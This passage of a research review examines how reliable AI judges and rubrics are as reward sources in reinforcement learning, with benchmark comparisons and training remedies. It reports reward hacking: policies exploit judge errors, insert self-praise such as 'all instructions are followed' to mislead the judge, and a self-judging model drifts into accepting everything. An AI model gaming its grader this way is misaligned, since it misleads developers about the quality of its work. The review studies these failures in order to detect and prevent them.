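Estimating each rate also requires enough labels of the right kind. With only 70 unmet criteria, a judge whose true false positive rate is 10% could easily have a measured rate from 3% to 17%.

### Experts' agreement with each other

Experts disagree too, so a grader's agreement with experts should be compared with experts' agreement with one another. The most detailed data on this come from BankerVerifierBench, which Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) released in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*. It covers 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a valuation model in a spreadsheet. An AI agent attempted each task once. Two practicing bankers independently judged whether the resulting files met the tasks' criteria, 2,464 in all, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements and corrected other labels where necessary. The two bankers agreed on 92.1% of the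 criteria (kappa = 0.82).

The team also built Gandalf, a grading agent that opens the files, decides what to inspect for each criterion, and can write and run code. Running on Gemini 3 Flash, it agreed with the final labels on 90.8% of criteria. The published error counts imply a kappa of 0.79.

Gandalf's agreement figure is only slightly below the bankers', but the two measure different things. The bankers' figure is how often two people, who can both be wrong, agree with each other, while Gandalf's is how often it matches the reviewed labels. If the reviewer only settled disagreements, each banker differed from the final labels on about 4% of criteria on average, less than half Gandalf's error rate of 9.2%. This comparison somewhat favors the bankers, because the final labels started as their own.

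The error rate depends heavily on the type of criterion.

| What the grader has to do | Criteria | Gandalf's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Match a stated figure to its source | 399 | 4.8% |
| Confirm that required sections and files exist | 322 | 4.9% |
| Recalculate a figure | 522 | 7.0% |
| Check dates and their order | 123 | 7.0% |
| Match labels to the instructions word for word | 223 | 9.0% |
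| Assess disclosures and narrative claims | 129 | 10.3% |
| Apply accounting conventions | 113 | 10.9% |
| Trace a value from one sheet or file to another | 227 | 15.4% |
| Inspect layout and visual style | 406 | 16.1% |

Some of these mistakes look avoidable. An ordinary text comparison could settle most of the word-for-word labels, and a program can read the formulas that link one spreadsheet to another. Gandalf could have written such programs, but the model chose whether to do so. A developer could move these criteria from the judge to fixed code.

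Two versions of the Gandalf grader have similar overall scores but tend to make opposite errors. Dücker and colleagues use F1 on the unmet criteria as their main measure, because a grader that accepts everything would be right on 66.3% of criteria. Gandalf scored 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.849 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a difference that could be due to chance. But calculations from their counts show that it accepted about 14% of unmet criteria with Gemini and 3% with GPT-6.1 Sol, and rejected about 7% and 16% of met ones. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage than rejecting right ones, so the GPT-6.1 Sol version might be better for training, though nobody has trained a policy with either version.

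Agreement on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Archipelago, a rival grader that converts files to text before judging them, was wrong on 10.3% of the banking criteria but 21.8% of the criteria for personal tasks such as scheduling and messaging. Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% of the criteria for those personal tasks. Dücker and colleagues have an interest in the results because they all work at Handshake AI and developed both the test and the winning grader. RewardKit, an independently developed grader with a similar design, came within 0.012 of Gandalf's F1 with each of four models and cost 24% to 44% less.

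### Expert labels for scientific work

There is less data for science. The closest equivalent is *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which collected 7,347 expert verdicts on reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Specialists wrote the tasks and the criteria, then graded three models' reports. When two more specialists in the same field regraded 1,127 of the verdicts, agreement was very high, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.912.

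The table shows how well four judges matched the experts on half of the data. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the cost of grading the whole test.

| Judge | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 82.6 | $41.46 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 90.2 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 80.9 | $30.34 |
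| GPT-OSS-120B, mixed effort | 89.5 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 79.7 | $0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.8 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 68.4 | $0.56 |

No judge that Wang and colleagues tried scored above 70.2 in chemistry, although many scored above 85 in physics. A developer who tested one of those judges only on physics would have overestimated its performance in chemistry. The kappa of 0.912 covers all fields together, so it doesn't show whether chemists also agree less with each other. Most judges did better on criteria about retrieving information than on criteria about reasoning, which made up 63% of the rubrics. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

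For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues manually graded attempts to replicate five machine-learning papers and compared several judges' verdicts with their own. The judge they chose, based on o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.83 and cost $66 per paper. This F1 covers code, execution and results together, so it could hide the same kind of imbalance as the 90% in the half-life example.

HealthBench includes physicians' verdicts on its criteria. Plesner and colleagues cite the HealthBench paper as evidence that, on some tasks, strong judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Their own experiments use three language models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as the reference. On 454 HealthBench criteria, pairs of these models agreed 84.4% to 90.8% of the time (kappa 0.67 to 0.81), and all three agreed on 81.5% of the criteria. At least one model must be wrong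 on each of the remaining criteria, so the three models' average error rate is at least 6%.

Two people with expertise in rubric data also reviewed 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no mistakes. That is reassuring, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%. The paper doesn't describe the reviewers as physicians.

### When the reference answer is wrong

A checker can only be as accurate as its reference answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. The table gives the physicists' explanation for each failure across four benchmarks.

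| Benchmark | Grader | Failures reviewed | Flawed question or reference | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Rules | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Rules | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Rules and a judge | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | Judge | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

The model was actually at fault in 12 of 250 cases. The paper's total of 308 includes two more benchmarks, where physicists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them. In one PHYBench question, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the program gave the model's answer no credit, not even the partial credit for similar formulas.

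The graders that relied on rules alone made far more mistakes. On sound questions, they rejected a correct answer on 40 of 87 in PHYBench and 48 of 74 in PRISM-Physics. Graders that included a model judge did so on 3 of 82 in UGPhysics and 4 of 116 in HLE-Physics. The questions differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it supports having a model recheck the answers that code rejects. It also suggests that low final-answer scores on PRISM-Physics, such as GPT-5's 29.4%, may be partly due to checker errors.

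Reference answers can be wrong even when specialists write them for the benchmark. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and their solutions from specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The team had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected the errors, all of the answers first marked wrong turned out to be right. Two other questions left a convention open, so the team had to accept more than one answer.

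Chandra and colleagues decided against a model judge because it would add another source of error. Instead, they assigned values to the symbols in each problem so that every answer was numerical. This removed the need to recognize equivalent formulas but couldn't protect against wrong reference answers.

The effect of a wrong reference on training depends on whether any rollout matches it. If all eight rollouts find the true answer, the checker rejects them all and the group provides no signal. But if one rollout makes the same mistake as the specialist, training reinforces that mistake and makes the seven correct rollouts less likely.

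Both reviews started from answers that had failed, so they could find false negatives (correct answers that lost credit) but not false positives (wrong answers that the graders accepted). Ansari and colleagues can therefore give a rate only for false negatives. To measure both rates, a developer also has to have experts review a random sample of accepted answers.

### Does closer agreement lead to better training?

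In "A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough", Plesner and colleagues tested whether the judge that agrees best with a trusted reference also trains the best policy. They screened 52 language models as judges, chose 12, and used them to train Qwen3 models with GRPO on HealthBench and on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions with rubrics. They measured each judge's agreement with three reference models on a fixed set of responses. The reference models later scored the trained policies on other questions, but supplied no training rewards.

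The table shows some of the results on difficult HealthBench questions, with scores from 0 to 1 for policies of two sizes.

| Training judge | F1 with references | 8B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | no completed run |
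| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Agreement with the references is informative, but it doesn't correctly rank the judges by the quality of the policies they train. Grok 4.20 agreed less with the references than GPT-OSS-20B did but trained a better policy. The clearest exception is again Qwen3 8B, whose policies declined for unknown reasons. In the screening, it returned no verdict on 8% of criteria, and the agreement figures exclude these cases, but there is no evidence that they caused the decline.

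LFM2 24B was little better than guessing, with an accuracy of 52%. When it was the judge, the smallest policy's answers shrank from about 800 tokens to about one token. The 8-billion-parameter policy still improved with this judge, and on difficult financial questions it gained more than half as much as it did with the best judge. So some of the improvement with better judges probably has little to do with accurate verdicts either. On PRBench, answers grew toward the limit of 5,000 tokens with every judge, and longer answers tend to meet more criteria.

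Grading 1,000 HealthBench responses cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 under the reference procedure and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. At those prices, grading the 96,000 rollouts of a 100-step run would cost about $12,800 with Claude and $43 with Gemma. Claude used about four times as many tokens as Gemma, so most of the difference comes from its higher price per token.

On average across all the tests, Gemma 4 26B cut grading costs by 98.8%. Policies trained with it scored 0.010 below those trained with the best judge in each test and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy saved 99.7% but achieved 82% of the improvement, and only 46% on the full mix of HealthBench questions. Plesner and colleagues picked both options after seeing the results, so a developer who applied the same rules to new judges might do worse. They also didn't run controlled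 repeats, so small gaps between policies could be due to chance. They never trained with Claude Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a cheap judge matches it. Like Dücker and colleagues, they work at Handshake AI.

### Cheap judges and inaccurate judges

This result is compatible with the one from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose weak judge gave the policy more and more undeserved credit. Their evidence is about inaccurate judges rather than inexpensive ones, since their strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, one of the inexpensive models that Plesner and colleagues tested. In ProfBench, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-4.1 nano did much worse at nearly the same price as GPT-OSS-120B, so a low price is no reason to reject a judge.

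The two teams also measured different outcomes. Mahmoud and colleagues ran a dedicated test for reward hacking, while Plesner and colleagues scored the final policies only with rubrics. Even Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge raised rubric scores, so rubrics alone could have missed much of the harm.

A third reason is that GRPO depends on how a judge ranks rollouts for the same prompt, which agreement on individual criteria doesn't measure. Suppose four rollouts truly meet 1, 2, 3 and 4 of five equally weighted criteria. Judge X gives each of them credit for one criterion too many, which leaves their order unchanged. Judge Y makes only three mistakes, compared with X's four, but it denies the best rollout credit for two criteria and gives the worst one credit for an extra criterion, so the two tie.

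| Grader | Criteria credited | Correct verdicts | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 of 20 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Judge X | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 16 of 20 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Judge Y | 2, 2, 3, 2 | 17 of 20 | −0.58, −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 |

Judge Y agrees with the experts more often than Judge X does, but training with Y makes the best rollout less likely. Training with X has the same effect as training with the experts' scores.

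Consistency is no substitute for accuracy, since a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. Across most of the runs by Plesner and colleagues, a judge's accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in policy scores associated with the choice of judge, while its tendency to repeat its own verdicts accounted for less than 1%.

A better test of a training judge is to have experts score several rollouts for each prompt, then correlate their scores with the judge's within each group. In the example, this correlation is 1.00 for Judge X and 0.26 for Judge Y. BankerVerifierBench can't be used for this test because it has only one attempt at each task. ProfBench has three reports per task, but each comes from a different model. Rollouts from a single policy are usually more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

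## How can the judge be kept reliable through a long training run?

A judge that agreed well with experts before training can still fail later, because the policy's responses shift toward whatever the judge wrongly rewards. A longer run leaves more time for this shift.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that these mistakes can also spread between prompts, because many criteria recur. If thousands of rubrics ask for a "well-organized" answer, a policy can earn that credit on all of those prompts by opening with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the response contains, and each prompt reinforces the habit.

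The pattern predates rubrics. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied policies trained on learned reward models, using a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. According to Yang, Guo and colleagues, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell as optimization continued, a pattern known as reward over-optimization.

### Scoring the policy with a reference judge

The most direct way to detect over-optimization is to have a better judge grade the policy at regular intervals. Yang, Guo and colleagues did this every 20 steps on separate test questions, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics, both scores rose until about step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the reference score had fallen to about 28%, while the training judge's score had risen to 72%.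 On science questions, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

The direction of the two curves is more informative than the distance between them. A training judge that always scores 10 points too high would keep the curves 10 points apart, but it couldn't make one fall while the other rises. A reference judge whose errors change as the policy changes could do that, as the team acknowledges. Length may also explain part of the decline in science, because late in training every response from the ordinary run reached the length limit. A cut-off answer deserves a lower score, but a program can detect the cutoff without a judge.

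Monitoring is affordable because it needs few gradings. The paper's figures imply about 1,000 rollouts per training step on the science data, so grading 703 test responses every 20 steps adds only about 3% to the number of gradings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so it is expensive as a source of rewards but practical for this small amount of monitoring. When the reference scores show that something has gone wrong, a developer can look for the cause using the exploitation rate for each component or a log-reading detector like CHERRL's.

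### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. It relies on a policy writing much better responses when the rubric is in its prompt. Even before training, their model with the rubric in its prompt scored 0.75 on medical questions and 0.65 on science questions, as graded by the reference panel. The policies trained with the weak judge always scored more than 0.3 lower without the rubric than with it.

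The self-internalization gap compares the policy's probabilities with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [ℓ(response | prompt) − ℓ(response | prompt and rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to a response. Given the rubric, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 test prompts, and ℓ is then computed for each response with and without the rubric. Suppose ℓ averages −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.6 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.1, which means the policy has become almost as likely to write such responses without the rubric as with it.

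In the two runs with a weak judge, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then stalled or widened. With a strong judge, it kept narrowing until the end. Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two measures that both improve for most of a run will correlate anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint.

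A developer can therefore keep the checkpoint with the highest Δ. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on policies of three sizes with the weak medical judge. The panel's score at the chosen checkpoint was at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest. The method worked, but relying on the training judge's score would have reduced quality only slightly in these runs. Each measurement of Δ requires 3,000 sampled responses and two probability calculations per response, but no judge calls.

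The gap can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though judges without the rubric mostly preferred the original model's answers. For the half-life task, the developer should also show the policy only the criteria the judge grades. If the prompt contained the accepted half-life, the policy could copy it, and the gap would partly measure the policy's recall of textbook values.

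### Hiding some criteria at each step

Rubric Dropout changes which criteria count toward the reward. At each step, the trainer randomly removes a fraction f of the rubric, always keeping at least three criteria, and computes

R = Σₖ mₖwₖvₖ / Σₖ mₖwₖ

where mₖ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that the trainer drops. All rollouts for a prompt share the same selection, because GRPO would otherwise compare responses graded on different rubrics. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method adds no judging cost and the developer can keep logging the full score.

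Randomly dropping criteria during training is meant to make tricks that satisfy a single criterion less dependable. Suppose one response leads its group by 0.8 points on one criterion, and another leads its own group by 0.2 points on each of four. If the trainer drops each criterion with probability one half, both leads shrink to 0.4 points on average. But the first lead is either 0 or 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.2. The extra noise may slow the learning of one-criterion tricks. Such tricks still earn reward on average, because dropping a criterion withholds the reward without adding a penalty. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this argument as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

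The table shows scores from the reference judge. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Field and policy size | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
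| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually softened the decline but never prevented it. In every row, the ordinary policy scored higher at its peak than either dropout policy did later. A developer who monitors the run with a reference judge and stops in time would therefore do better than one who relies on dropout and trains to step 600. Dropout also had little effect on the peaks, so it mainly limits the damage from stopping too late.

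The medical gains may also be partly luck. The team repeated only one setup, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2. The other averaged 23.1, about the same as the policy scored without dropout. The science gains are larger, but each comes from a single run.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because independent dropout at 50% removes both criteria in a pair only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. Yang, Guo and colleagues report that it improved on independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in both fields at all three sizes. The largest gain comes from the later runs of the repeated medical setup. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

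The half-life rubric has only three criteria, so dropout would never remove any of them unless the developer first split them into smaller ones. Dropping a reliable programmatic check that serves as a gate also makes little sense in a hybrid reward. The paper suggests setting the dropout rate to zero for criteria that must always count, but doesn't test this.

### Repairing rubrics before training

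Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find a rubric's loopholes before the policy does. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats two steps:

1. A language model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and describes its defect. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the response full marks and another model confirms that the defect is real and serious.
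2. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision takes effect only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact.

The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early if three in a row produce no accepted revision. For the half-life task, an attacker might write that it discarded three readings "because they did not fit the curve". This technically justifies the exclusions, but with circular reasoning. A repaired criterion could require a reason that doesn't depend on the fit, such as a fault recorded in the detector log.

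The team tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad responses, accuracy was only 71.7%. The gain didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

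Policies trained with the repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. They also improved on HealthBench questions, although they were trained on general prompts. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 28.9 across five aspects of quality before training, 29.6 after training with the original rubrics and 32.2 after training with the repaired ones.

However, these runs provide little evidence about long training. With 2,000 prompts, batches of 128 and three passes through the data, each run had only about 47 updates. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel's score with the weak medical judge didn't peak until step 250. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also don't track a reference score during training, and they describe their evidence about reward hacking as indirect.

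The attacker may also miss the flaws that the policy will exploit. It finds flaws that a capable model can think of, but Lyu and colleagues found that which flaw a policy exploits first depends partly on what the policy already tends to write. Running the attacks takes several model calls per round for every prompt, though the developer only has to do this once. A mistaken verdict about a defect can also add a bad criterion to the rubric, where it stays for the whole run.

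### Adding criteria during training

A developer can revise the rubric as the policy changes to catch problems that appear only during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) pair eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. A language model looks for differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria, which the judge applies along with the original ones.

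In one of the paper's examples, a rubric about testing for carbon dioxide gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same score as one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two responses makes it easy to write criteria that separate them.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the error in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing ones, so adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But they assume that the new criterion belongs in the true list and has the right weight. A model that misinterprets a difference can add a criterion that makes the reward worse.

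In training runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method improved results by up to 8% over the original rubrics alone. People wrote the test rubrics, which contained none of the added criteria, so the improvement didn't come simply from scoring well on those criteria. The method requires considerable extra computation, because every prompt needs eight control responses and eight comparisons at each step, and the judge has more to grade. The general prompts started with about 10 criteria each, so adding eight nearly doubles the rubric.

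The choice of control affects which changes the method can detect. If responses get slightly longer at every step, comparing them with the previous step's policy may show almost no difference, while comparing them with the original model would make the change obvious. Even so, the paper reports that the previous policy worked about as well as the original model, if not better.

Scores from different steps also can't be compared if the rubric changes between them. Suppose a half-life report earns 8 of 10 points, or 0.80. If the method then adds criteria worth 5 points and the same report earns 1 of them, its score falls to 9/15, or 0.60. GRPO still works because it compares only rollouts graded on the same rubric. But a developer can't use the training reward to measure progress, and any fixed threshold, such as a minimum rubric score for a gate, becomes stricter unintentionally. The developer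 can still track progress by grading saved responses at regular intervals with an unchanged rubric and judge.

### Training the judge on expert labels

The remedies so far change the rubric, but the judge can also be trained. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with complex instructions and a training method called RIFL. To train the judge, the team had experts mark whether responses met each criterion and explain why. They first trained Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these assessments on about 5,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of criteria on which the judge agreed with the experts.

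The judge's F1 score against expert labels rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first training stage and to 0.728 after the second. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training, so a developer who can afford a stronger judge may not need thousands of expert assessments to reach a similar score.

Early in the RIFL project, the policy learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The team therefore added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of odd artifacts, such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. RIFL gives a reward of 1 only if a response meets every criterion, so a response that fails either of the new ones can't earn it. With a weighted sum, the policy could have kept praising itself and lost only a little reward.

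A program can do much of the checking for completeness, because the software that generates a response records whether it ended normally or hit the length limit. Self-praise is harder to define, so a judge makes more sense for detecting it.

The policy met all the criteria on 58.1% of the benchmark, up from 51.4% before training. He et al. write that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but support this with examples instead of measured rates. The two added criteria are also fixed, so they address only the tricks the team had already seen.

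The paper also compares RIFL's strict reward with softer ones. Rewarding the fraction of criteria met lowered the average score to 53.6%. The paper lists an average of 55.7% for an equal mixture of the strict and fractional rewards, but the mixture's scores in the three categories were 55.7%, 53.3% and 49.5%, which average 52.8%. The mixture therefore did slightly worse than the fractional reward alone.

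### When the judge learns alongside the policy

The policy's responses keep changing, so it seems natural to keep training the judge on recent ones, but these need labels. Expert labels can teach the judge about new tricks, though someone has to pay for them throughout the run. If the judge or the policy supplies the labels instead, existing mistakes can become training data.

Some methods train a judge or rubric writer separately, then keep its rubrics fixed while the policy trains. Rubric-ARM, for example, uses alternating reinforcement learning to train a model that writes rubrics and judges responses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues class its rubrics as static. In their tests, these rubrics picked the better response 68.5% of the time, slightly less often than rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote without special training. The two systems use different underlying models, so this doesn't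 show that alternating training is ineffective.

The most extreme arrangement uses one model as both policy and judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on instructions where a program can check compliance. During training, the model graded its own responses against a checklist. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark graded by a program, fell from 73.9% before training to 55.1% after 400 steps of self-judging.

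A policy with a separate judge can raise its reward only by changing its responses. When the policy and the judge share the same parameters, an update can also raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, and nothing in the reward distinguishes the two. Once the judge accepts nearly everything, which the team calls "always-yes collapse", the policy has nothing left to learn from.

### Can fixed checks anchor the judge?

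Dash and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing whether fixed labels can keep a changing judge accurate. They added three safeguards. First, the model also trained as a judge on "gold" examples, which are responses with known labels for each criterion. Second, it trained to judge its own recent responses, using its repeated verdicts as labels when enough of them agreed. Third, a penalty discouraged "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed part of the checklist.

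| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| Policy judges itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Fixed copy of the original policy | 200 | 73.8% |
| Policy judges itself, gold examples and penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| Same, plus recent responses | 100 | 76.3% |
| Same, with eight verdicts per criterion instead of three | 100 | 77.0% |
| Separate judge, GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
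| Program | 200 | 87.2% |

With the safeguards, self-judging produced a small improvement, but a separate, more capable judge produced a much larger one. The runs with safeguards lasted only 100 steps, which is too short to show whether the judge stays reliable through a long run. They also all used the gold examples, so these figures don't show how much the fixed labels contributed.

The gold labels probably matter. The penalty applies only to responses that the judge has failed on at least one criterion, so it disappears if the judge accepts everything. The labels from recent responses don't help either, because the same lenient judge produces them. Only the gold labels can still correct the judge's verdicts.

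A program could easily supply such examples for a hybrid reward. The simplest approach is to have the judge grade some criteria that code also checks, such as the unit of the half-life, and to reject any update that makes the judge agree with the code less often. This would catch a judge that has started to accept everything, but it would miss one that has become too lenient about outliers while still recognizing a wrong unit.

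Simulated data could bring the anchor closer to the criterion that matters. Suppose a program generates decay counts, corrupts three readings as a faulty detector would, and records each fault in a laboratory log. Because the program created the faults, it can label the policy's choice of which readings to discard as right or wrong, which nobody can do with certainty for real data. The developer could add new examples of this kind throughout training, including responses from the current policy.

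None of these experiments tested whether accuracy on such examples carries over to real measurements. Real faults are more varied than simulated ones, and a correct list of discarded readings doesn't prove that the policy gave a good reason for discarding them. Programmatic checks alone don't guarantee continued improvement either, since many benchmark scores in the RLR3 experiments leveled off or fell when code supplied the whole reward. The developer would therefore still need experts to label a sample of recent responses from time to time.
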